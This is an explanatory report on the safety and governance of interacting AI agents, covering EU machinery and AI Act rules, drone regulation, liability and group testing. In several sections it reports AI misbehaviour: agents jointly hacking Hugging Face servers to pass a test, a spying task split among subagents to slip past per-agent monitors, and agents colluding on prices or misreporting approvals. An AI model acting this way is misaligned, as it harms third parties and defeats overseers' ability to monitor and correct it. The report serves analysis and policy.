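*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes values meant to keep an agent open to shutdown even when it can copy itself. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study pairs of agents that can always ask a human for supervision, and work out what an agent facing an adversary must believe to ask for it. A corrigible group therefore remains possible, but corrigible members don't guarantee one, so a developer has to establish corrigibility for the group as well as for each member.

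A group of agents can also carry out a harmful task that each agent would refuse if it saw the whole task. Anderson describes how hackers used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking parts and had Claude subagents carry them out. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. Anderson also cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that check each agent's record separately fail against this kind of attack.

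The same may be true of ethical behaviour more generally. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often act less ethically than a single agent running the same model. Contact with the group may make each agent behave worse, or the organisation may produce worse decisions even though its members haven't changed. Better training of individual agents might help in the first case, but the second would require checks on the organisation's decisions.

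The Hugging Face attack is a less clear example. Most of the agents involved had probably been looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so the group didn't form from well-behaved agents. The group could still do things that its members couldn't do alone, since some of its experiments needed one agent to end its run and another to read the result.

### How behaviour spreads between agents

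It is hard to tell whether agents copy one another or behave alike because they run on the same model. The message board has examples of both. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. The next morning, a third agent clearly copied the idea. It looked at an existing mailbox, decided to adopt the "new convention" and made its own.

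It is also unclear why the agents rushed to join the attack. They could see that others were taking part, and some gave this as a reason. But they had just learned that the attack worked, which would have interested any agent with the same goal. Anderson adds that agents already looking for ways to cheat may have been unusually easy to influence, because the group gave them an excuse.

Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas and behaviour spread between agents, and Anderson reports that they found the risk easy to mitigate at present. This is reassuring about the cases they tested, but Anderson suspects the ideas most likely to spread in a real group are hard to reproduce in an experiment. In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), two agents in a group of ten had extra instructions meant to change the group's behaviour, but the other eight didn't pick up the new behaviour. Those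 eight had no obvious reason to adopt it, whereas agents on the message board expected to benefit from one another's methods.

Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied a channel that would be much harder to filter or monitor. In their scenario, influence passes through subliminal associations, which a model can pick up from text that doesn't openly express them. A filter that searches messages for harmful requests would find nothing to remove. This is a possible route, but there is no evidence that it played a part in the July attack.

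Behaviour can also spread through material that agents leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier group and used them to regain control of the package service. Stopping every member of a group therefore isn't enough if its files remain where new agents can read them.

### What earlier research foresaw

Researchers in robotics and biology had long known that groups can do things no member plans. Reynolds's simulated flocks and ants' scent trails are examples, and they help to explain how a few notes could draw in hundreds of agents. But an engineer normally chooses a robot swarm's rules and means of communication. The robots don't build a new channel after losing the old one, recruit volunteers or argue about whether to obey a veto. *The Crowd in the Machine* points out that research on human crowds and organisations covers more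 of this behaviour.

AI researchers had given more specific warnings. Anderson cites a 2025 report in which Hammond and colleagues said that a group of agents could acquire dangerous abilities or aims that no single member has. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* described the danger of rogue swarms and of attacks divided among several agents. Researchers have studied malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent since at least 2024.

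Anderson concludes that all of the recent incidents had been anticipated. This is true of the general types of danger, but foreseeing them didn't lead to suitable precautions. When testing resumed on 7 July, OpenAI's incident leaders hadn't grasped the significance of the earlier message board. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older models, and says it didn't revisit this decision quickly enough. Developers' published safety tests still mostly examine single agents, and such tests can't show how a large group would develop.

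Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. Agents with ambitious goals need more resources, so they have more reason to recruit others. The July attack supports part of this argument, because agents mainly looked for help once they were stuck. But the group showed no sign of becoming more ambitious over time. It was still trying to pass a test while it was breaking into another company's servers.

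## Standards and law for robot fleets

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require the maker of a robot fleet to assess both each machine and how the machines affect one another. It replaces a 2006 directive that assumed a moving machine had a driver or an operator.

### Certifying a fleet of warehouse trucks

Certification starts from hazards. A manufacturer doesn't have to prove that a fleet will always behave correctly, but it has to look for the ways the fleet could hurt someone and deal with each of them. Suppose a company makes a fleet of 20 driverless trucks that carry pallets through aisles where people also walk. It goes through these steps, and repeats them if a protective measure creates a new hazard:

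1. **Setting the limits.** The company states what the trucks are for, where they may drive and how much they may carry. It also has to consider misuse that it can reasonably foresee, such as a worker riding on a pallet.
2. **Listing the hazards.** A truck could hit someone, drop its load or trap a person against a rack. Some hazards involve the whole fleet. If a fire alarm makes every truck stop where it is, several of them could block an exit.
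3. **Estimating the risks.** The company considers how severe each injury could be and how likely it is. A loaded truck can kill, and people may cross its path hundreds of times a day, so the company has to reduce this risk.
4. **Reducing the risks.** The company must first try to design the hazard out, for example with a separate walkway. Where people and trucks still have to meet, it adds protection, such as a scanner that triggers the brakes. Warnings and training come last, for the risks that remain.
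5. **Verifying the measures.** The company tests whether the protection works under the conditions it set in the first step.

For example, suppose the scanner reliably detects a person 3 m ahead, the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds, and an empty truck slows by 1 m/s every second. At 2 m/s, the truck travels 0.4 m before the brakes respond and 2 m while braking, so it stops within 2.4 m. A fully loaded truck slows by only 0.6 m/s every second and needs 3.7 m, which is more than the 3 m available. If the company limits loaded trucks to 1.7 m/s, they stop within 2.8 m.

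For most machines, the manufacturer can do this assessment itself. It then compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the product meets the requirements and attaches the CE mark. An independent body must be involved only for certain categories of higher-risk machinery.

### What the ISO standards cover

The Machinery Regulation sets general requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Manufacturers don't have to follow these standards, but if the EU has officially listed one, authorities presume that a product meeting it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

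The main standard for the trucks in the example is ISO 3691-4, which sets safety requirements and explains how to verify them. It covers machines such as automated guided vehicles, autonomous mobile robots and tunnel tuggers (ISO, 2023). The standard applies to driverless trucks "and their systems". A system includes the control system even if that is separate from the truck, so fleet-management software on a server can fall within the standard's scope.

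Industrial robots, such as the arms in a car factory, have their own standard, ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Its first part is for robot manufacturers and "addresses the robot as an incomplete machine" (ISO, 2025). Most of an arm's hazards depend on how it is used, including whether it holds a sponge or a saw and whether another arm is within reach. The second part therefore covers the finished application and the cell where the robots work, including hazards that arise when several robots share the cell.

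The updated ISO 10218 states many functional-safety requirements that the earlier edition only implied, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. Functional safety concerns whether a protective function, such as stopping when someone opens a gate, works when needed, even if a component fails. The first part of ISO 10218 doesn't apply to airborne, underwater or medical robots, or to service robots in places open to the public. A robot that moves from a factory to a hospital corridor therefore needs a different standard, even if its hardware is unchanged.

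### When the law treats a group as one machine

The Machinery Regulation's definition of a machine includes a group of machines that work towards the same end and are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". A fleet controlled by one traffic planner seems to fit this description, although the definition doesn't mention fleets. The manufacturer of such a group has to assess the risks from interactions between its members. This requirement directly addresses non-composition, since trucks that are safe individually can still be unsafe as a fleet.

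If machines are designed to work together, a stop control on one must also be able to stop the others when their continued operation could be dangerous. A lost network connection must not create a hazard, so a truck can't depend on a message from the server to avoid hitting someone. All of these are safety requirements in the sense used at the start, so a fleet stuck in a permanent deadlock could meet every one of them.

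Driverless mobile machines must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. Where relevant, they must also have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor them remotely. The supervisor can only start a machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see where it is going, directly or through a device. The machine must carry out its own safety functions even while following the supervisor's order, and it can't run if the supervisory function is off. The regulation doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise, but it requires a complete and accurate view of each machine's operation, which becomes harder to maintain as the fleet grows.

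### Safety functions based on machine learning

The Machinery Regulation has stricter rules for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An independent body has to assess these functions, whether they come as a separate component or as part of a machine. The reason given in the regulation's introduction is that such systems depend on data, are hard to interpret and act autonomously, which could make harm more likely and more severe.

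It is unclear whether the stricter rule for "self-evolving" systems covers a model that stops learning before the customer receives it. Suppose a neural network learns to recognise people from a million images, and the manufacturer then fixes its parameters. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, argues that the network still counts as self-evolving because its behaviour evolved during training and is just as hard to predict afterwards. But the regulation's introduction exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A fixed network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its responses in the ordinary sense. The reasons for the stricter rule support the blog's interpretation, while the word "self-evolving" counts against it. A manufacturer who guesses wrong could sell a machine without a legally required assessment.

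A barrier function written by an engineer wouldn't need this assessment. A language model that only assigns jobs to the trucks wouldn't need it either, as long as a separate system keeps the trucks from hitting people. The law defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. If the designers relied on the model to keep trucks away from people, it would be performing a safety function.

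Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Their safety software must be able to record data about its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

Such a machine might also have come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. In July 2026, the EU amended that act, moving machinery to a different section of its list of products, so most of its requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, on matters such as risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery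 Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments under the two laws.

According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the change was proposed at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. An article in the trade publication Gazete Makina called it a dangerous step backwards for worker safety, because products in the original section automatically come under the AI Act's strictest rules. However, the amendment requires a consistent level of protection, and the AI Act's rules for products wouldn't have applied before August 2028 either. The Commission could be late with its text, or Parliament or the member states could block it. Because machinery has already left the stricter section, a delay beyond August 2028 would leave a gap in the AI-specific rules, though the general safety requirements would still apply.

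### Drones and the number of aircraft per operator

The Machinery Regulation doesn't cover air transport, so drones come mainly under aviation law. In the United States, the current rule for most commercial drones, Part 107, allows a pilot to fly only one aircraft at a time. An operator needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to have one person control a drone light show. As CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains, flights out of the pilot's sight also usually need an individual waiver, which seriously limits the use of drones when a disaster area stretches for dozens of miles.

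In August 2025, the FAA proposed a new rule, Part 108, to make drone flights beyond visual line of sight routine. The current rule covers individual pilots, while the new one would cover organisations, according to AirData's *Part 108*. A delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active drones, and one with a larger fleet would need a certificate, which involves closer scrutiny. The drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites with approved boundaries, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports.

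The FAA's Part 108 rule was still not final on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). It had been under review at the White House's regulatory office since 10 July.

Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone, with exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Right of way is hard to assign here because the drone can't easily detect an aircraft that sends no signal, and the aircraft's pilot may not be able to see a small drone. Reciprocal collision avoidance also fails if one side doesn't do its part. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January, and Ryan reports that a government audit later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance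 between drones and crewed aircraft.

U-space is the EU's system for coordinating drones from different operators, under a regulation that has applied since January 2023. Operators must use four digital services, but only in areas that a member state has designated. These services identify each drone and its position, show where flights are restricted, report nearby traffic and authorise flights. Before a flight, the authorisation service checks whether the planned route would conflict in space and time with one it has already approved, much like the reservation table in a warehouse. Emergency and other special flights have priority, and the service handles other requests in the order they arrive. Operators therefore don't need a common owner or a shared fleet manager to avoid planning conflicting flights.

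### Why this approach works for robots

Hazard-based certification needs someone to carry it out and take responsibility for the result. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must put its name and address on the machine, or on the packaging or documents if there isn't room. It must also keep the technical file for at least 10 years and correct, withdraw or recall a product that doesn't meet the rules. Authorities can request the source code if they need it to check a machine. A company that builds a machine for its own use has the same basic duties as one that builds machines to sell.

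A limited workspace also keeps the list of hazards manageable. The instructions for a driverless machine must specify where it may travel and which zones are dangerous. A manufacturer can measure a truck's stopping distance on the floor where it will operate, but couldn't test it on every surface. The law only requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable hazards and misuse. For a truck, most of these involve a heavy object moving too close to a person, and stopping it usually makes the person safer. It is harder to protect people from drones this way, because a drone that cuts its motors falls.

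### Software updates and mixed fleets

A software update can change a machine after its assessment. The original assessment should cover any updates the manufacturer already plans, and the control system must allow a record of each new version of the safety software to be kept for five years. An unplanned update requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", which means that it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that the machine therefore needs certain new protection, such as a guard or device that requires changes to the machine's safety controls.

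Suppose an update that the manufacturer hadn't planned raises the top speed of the empty trucks from 2 to 2.5 m/s. They now need 3.6 m to stop, but their scanners still detect obstacles only up to 3 m ahead. If the trucks need a new scanner that requires changes to the safety controls, the update is a substantial modification. Now suppose an update to the traffic planner sends three times as many trucks past a busy doorway. This also increases the risk, but it might not require a new protective device, so it could fall outside the definition. An employer would still have duties under workplace safety law, but the fleet might not need a new assessment under the Machinery Regulation.

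It can be unclear who is responsible for a fleet that combines trucks from several makers. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, advises warehouse owners to carry out at least a new risk analysis before adding a different type of machine. It warns that if the analysis finds new or greater hazards for the overall system, the owner legally becomes the system's manufacturer. The definition of a substantial modification is narrower, because the hazards must also make new protection necessary. But even without a substantial modification, an owner who combines separate machines into one coordinated system for its own use may count as the manufacturer.

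The owner may lack the information to do that job, because it has to assess how the trucks interact and each maker may keep the details of its control software private. A common message format, such as the German VDA 5050 interface, lets one fleet manager send orders to trucks from different makers, but using it isn't evidence that the trucks are safe together. For instance, an emergency button supplied with one maker's trucks may not stop another's.

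If two companies run separate fleets in the same building, the trucks may not count as a single machine, because they don't work towards the same end. Each manufacturer still has to make its own trucks safe around foreseeable obstacles, including other vehicles. But the duty to assess a group's interactions applies only when the machines function as a whole, so it may not cover hazards that arise when two independent fleets meet.

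## Governing LLM agents that interact

LLM agents with different owners can interact whenever one company buys something from another, whereas robot fleets with different owners meet only where they share a building or a road. Suppose a company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, and they agree on an order that neither company wanted. Both agents may have followed their instructions, so it is unclear who should bear the loss. If the purchasing agent passed part of the job to a subagent, someone also has to establish whether the subagent had authority to buy. The exchange may be over before a person reads the first message. Earlier tests of the two agents may also be out of date if the supplier has since changed its model.

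Reid and colleagues organised these problems into a framework in August 2026, with funding from the Australian government. They sort groups of agents into three tiers according to the rules that any two interacting agents are sure to share. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept common rules. In the third, which they call open environments, agents meet with no central authority. They then ask how well four practices hold up in each tier:

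- attribution, which means tracing an outcome to the agents that caused it and to the people or organisations behind them;
- authorisation, which means making sure that each agent acts on a mandate from someone entitled to give it;
- oversight, which means keeping agents' activity visible enough for people to understand it and step in;
- evaluation, which means establishing, before and during use, that the system is fit for its purpose.

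### One purchase under three sets of rules

Suppose first that a branch office orders servers from its own company's warehouse, and each side uses an agent. The company sets both agents' permissions and can read both logs and switch both agents off.

The branch's agent may lack permission to release expensive stock but get it released by asking the warehouse agent, which assumes that somebody approved the request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The remedy is to check the original requester's authority at every sensitive step, instead of treating a message from another agent as proof of it. If the company shuts down the branch's agent, subagents that it started may keep placing orders. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down to every subagent, and that subagents have time limits in case it doesn't reach them.

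In an example from the framework, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers from another company through an online marketplace. The negotiation lasts several days, and partway through the buyer realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

A company that owned both agents could cancel the order, but here the supplier may already have set stock aside, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could reduce this risk by requiring both agents to state the terms in a fixed format before they commit, and allowing a cooling-off period. It could also define words such as "delivery", which one agent might take to mean dispatch and the other arrival.

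When agents from two companies interact, each company holds only its own half of the record. Shared rules can require both companies to sign their logs, so that neither can later alter an entry without being detected. Signing commits a company to its account of events, but doesn't prove that the account is true.

Finally, suppose the agent finds a supplier on the open web. There may be no dispute process, and the supplier's good reputation may come from dozens of identities that one party controls (a Sybil attack). A few people can run a large number of agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers counted more than 1.5 million agents but could find only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents.

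Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as untrusted. A buyer can, for instance, let its own agent collect quotes but not place orders. An agent with broader powers has to rely on identity and reputation services that companies adopt voluntarily, and these are still immature.

A company can move into a harder tier without changing anything itself. Pactum's agents already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, and the suppliers still use human negotiators. If a supplier starts using an agent too, tests that assumed a human negotiator will no longer match the actual negotiation.

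### Harm without a single cause

Harm can occur even when no agent makes a mistake. In another of the framework's examples, many households use agents to shop for insurance or electricity. When one seller cuts its price slightly, a large share of the agents switch to it at once. The seller responds by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next seller, which does the same. Customers and sellers may both suffer, though no single switch caused the harm.

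Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation decide in advance who is accountable, for example the system's owner or whoever approved its use, so that nobody has to find a decisive culprit afterwards. The organisation also has to be able to trace each agent to a person. It can't do this when several agents share one login, or when one agent serves many people and the log doesn't show whose task it was doing. Existing identity technology can fix both problems, but it can't identify a culprit in the electricity market, where there isn't one.

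### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) shortens these terms to developers and users. In the marketplace example, the firm that sells the purchasing agent is its provider and the buyer is its deployer. The supplier's agent has its own provider and deployer. None of the Act's roles seems to carry responsibility for the group the two agents form when they interact.

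The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A deployer of such a system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and judging whether people can get credit. Buying servers isn't on the list, so an ordinary purchasing agent wouldn't be subject to these duties, however much money it spent.

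The high-risk rules also don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment that moved machinery to another part of the Act delayed them as well. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. Those for AI in regulated products follow in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

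EU rules for general-purpose models, the kind most LLM agents run on, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A company that connects fifty agents running on someone else's model doesn't take on these duties merely by connecting them.

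### Who pays when an agent is defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Several of its provisions suit groups of agents. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider how the product could foreseeably affect, or be affected by, other products that people are likely to use with it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, such as harm caused by two badly matched agents, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them without working out each business's share of the blame.

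However, only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. A company whose agent overpaid for servers can't claim, and neither can a household that only lost money because its agent kept switching electricity suppliers. They would have to rely on their contracts or on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed common rules on proving fault in AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

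### When the agents fix prices

Competition law in the EU and the United States prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices. In Anthropic's pricing test, described earlier, agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices. If real companies' agents did this, the companies might argue that no employee had made or known about the agreement.

In the EU, blaming an LLM agent for collusion would be a weak defence for a firm. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee who works under a firm's direction or control, so the firm remains liable for what the algorithm does. The comparison fits an LLM agent at least as well, since the agent can read and write the messages competitors use to reach a deal.

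Price matching without any contact is harder to regulate. A firm is generally allowed to watch its rivals' public prices and adapt to them, even if prices end up high. The agents that matched one another to the penny through a public listings board might therefore have broken no rule, although customers would pay as much as under an open agreement. Agreements could also become harder for investigators to find if agents stop writing in plain language.

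### National guidance and tests of single models

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before using it, to decide at which points a person must give approval, and to keep technical controls in place throughout the agent's life. It also gives some responsibility to the people who use agents, who need information and training to carry it out. Reid and colleagues cite the framework when they recommend that companies whose agents exchange data map those flows together, because each company can otherwise see only its own part.

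Cyber security agencies from Australia and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) also issued guidance in 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It is not legally binding.

The United States has relied mainly on standards and voluntary testing. Its standards institute is working on agent identity. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare (October 2026). Testing a model before release can reveal dangerous abilities, but the testers can't know which other agents it will interact with later.

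Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that current AI policy generally concentrates too much on what a model can do when its developer finishes training it. Abilities, they argue, increasingly come from what others add later, such as tools, extra computing time and teams of agents. Miscoordination, conflict and collusion don't show up when a developer tests one model alone. They therefore want rules for the agents' interactions as well, and expect companies that build unusually capable systems on someone else's model to take some responsibility for the risks. Existing laws on product liability, data protection and consumer rights often require this already.

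They consider the objections that the underlying model still limits what a system can do, since the most impressive systems run on the most advanced models, and that new layers of rules would be premature and spread regulators' resources too thinly. They reply that the new layers should supplement tests of models, and that waiting for such tests to fail would leave governments unprepared. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would share responsibility with its customers under this approach. The July attack on Hugging Face supports their diagnosis, because the agents' message board depended on a package service that no test of a single model would have included.

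### Oversight at machine speed

Suppose 50 agents each ask for approval four times an hour, and a person needs three minutes to check a request properly. A company would need ten full-time reviewers to keep up, and a smaller team would have to rush. People who approve a long run of good requests also tend to stop looking closely, which psychologists call automation bias. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to let overseers stop them and to help overseers stay aware of this bias, but these requirements don't give overseers more time to check each request.

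Reid and colleagues suggest letting software approve low-risk, reversible actions. If that covers 95% of requests, it leaves only ten an hour for human review, about half of one reviewer's workload. This approach depends on sorting the requests correctly. A rule that judged each payment separately would miss fraud split across several payments, like the example in the section on safety limits.

They also propose setting a maximum load per reviewer and slowing the agents down when requests exceed it. A company can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch. Reviewers need the power to stop an agent or undo its work, because being able only to click "approve" doesn't give them real control.

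When several agents work together, even a careful reviewer may not be able to tell why something happened, because the reasons are scattered across the agents' logs. A summary of who asked for what, and on whose behalf, at each handover would make the reasons easier to trace. Reid and colleagues advise keeping monitors' scores out of training, because agents can learn to evade a monitor that affects their rewards.

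Markets can also cope with speed by reducing it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped to briefly wipe about $1 trillion off American share values. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. A marketplace for agents could copy this, or require a delay between an agent's decision and the trade. No one can impose either measure across the open web. An operator who halted a service that thousands of agents relied on would also stop legitimate business, and it is unclear whether the law would protect the operator from claims.

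### Tests of whole groups

Most tests of groups of agents are simplified simulations. In one of the more detailed tests, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five simulated office workflows in which the organisation could break its own rules even if every agent acted reasonably. In the October 2026 version of the study, they ran the workflows 1,158 times, with ten models for each workflow.

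| What the agents had to do | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Compensate a customer who contacts several departments | Payments together exceeded the company's limit | 47 of 60 runs (78%) |
| Find the cause of an incident after a powerful executive blames a supplier | The official report wrongly blamed the supplier | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Pass on information about a discount | The customer got a false account of its approval | 38 of 150 (25%) |
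| Fetch data from a specialist agent on someone's behalf | The person received data they weren't allowed to see | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Send a contract to the right reviewer | It went to one without the necessary policy documents | 149 of 240 (62%) |

In the compensation test, each payment was within the limit of the agent that made it. The agents could look up earlier payments, but did so less often under more pressure to perform. In the data test, the specialist could ask what the person was entitled to see, but didn't in any of the 90 runs. The error rate fell from 20% to 1.7% when the false claim about the supplier came from an intern instead of the executive.

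No model was the safest in all five workflows, so a company couldn't solve the problem by switching models. Ma and colleagues got better results by having AI agents diagnose the failures and repair the workflows, for example by attaching the original requester's permissions to every data request. The targeted failures then occurred in only 3 of 100 new runs. However, a fresh audit of those runs found 30 other problems. The retest also used only one model per workflow.

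These rates don't predict how often such failures will happen in real companies, because Ma and colleagues designed the workflows to make the failures possible. All five workflows also take place inside one organisation. When agents belong to different companies, no company can put the whole group in a test environment. Reid and colleagues suggest joint exercises or, where those aren't possible, tests with imitations of the other side's agents. The accuracy of an imitation depends on the tester's guess about how the real agent behaves. A test can show that a hostile agent has a harmful ability but can't prove that it lacks one, because the agent may behave well in the test and misbehave later.

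Groups of agents also change faster than anyone can test them. If each of ten agents could be running either its old or new version, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and each needs several test runs because agents don't always act the same way twice. A booking agent might pass a test in a market with a few rivals and struggle six months later against dozens. Reid and colleagues recommend repeating tests as conditions change and comparing an agent's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour to detect drift.

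Many companies can't get even a single broad-purpose agent approved. A conventional risk assessment lists everything a system will do, which is impossible for an agent that can take on almost any task. One alternative is to approve each of the agent's plans separately. Another is to give the agent more duties as it builds up a good record, as with an apprentice. But the agent's developer may replace its model, and the record may then be a poor guide to how the agent will behave.

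Research on security has similar gaps. In the survey described earlier, Chu found no published defence for seven of the 28 combinations of target and timescale, although researchers had already documented attacks in three of the seven.

### Identifiers, incident reports and inquiries

Several proposals would make agents and their failures easier to trace. Goemans and colleagues suggest, among other measures, giving each agent a unique identifier. Payment companies have begun to introduce something similar. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. On the open web, no body has the authority to issue identifiers to every agent, and a company that issues them to its own agents has little reason to issue them to anyone else's. Identifiers are also difficult to withdraw without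 a central register that everyone checks.

Incident reports would help companies learn from one another's failures. Existing databases mostly record harm that has already become public, so they miss problems that companies discover and fix internally. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations that share a marketplace or platform agree to report incidents to one another, since a failure that starts with one company's agent may only become visible at another company.

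In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR urged companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. The researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full inquiry could take weeks or months.

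The inquiry into the July attack fell well short of this because its terms did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which METR had treated as central. A company that agrees to an inquiry voluntarily can limit what the investigators ask, so a legal duty would have to specify in advance what they can access.

Courts may obtain some of this information. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Under that argument, it wouldn't matter which of the 700 agents did what, because OpenAI ran all of them and chose the test conditions. The case could clarify what a company owes the public when it runs a large group of agents, but it is less likely to settle who is responsible when the agents belong to several companies.

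### Are the rules for human organisations enough?

Organisations already guard against people who make mistakes or pursue their own interests. They give staff only the access they need, stop anyone from approving their own payment requests, keep records and check their suppliers. Reid and colleagues think that much of this also applies to agents. The office simulations support this view, because most of the repairs were controls that an auditor would recognise. The July attack also involved a familiar human failure, because OpenAI's staff had underestimated an earlier warning.

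The argument against governing agents like employees rests on three differences between them. Agents can act faster than people can intervene. Copies of an agent share its flaws, so they are poor checks on one another. Agents are also hard to deter, because dismissal does not affect them and one that cheats on the open web can come back under another name.

An organisation that controls all the agents can manage their speed and copying. It can slow them down, limit their number and use a different model or a person for important checks. Slower agents with less freedom are less useful, perhaps much less useful, but the organisation has the power to impose these limits and a reason to do so, since it will be held responsible for any harm.

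Agents' changing identities are a more serious problem, because most law depends on finding someone to hold responsible. Fines and damages claims deter an agent's owner, not the agent. If nobody can find the owner, or the agent has outlived the company that started it, there is no one to sue. Some people have asked whether agents should then count as legal persons, a question that Reid and colleagues leave to lawyers. Legal personhood would help a victim only if the agent had its own money and couldn't escape the claim by changing its identity.
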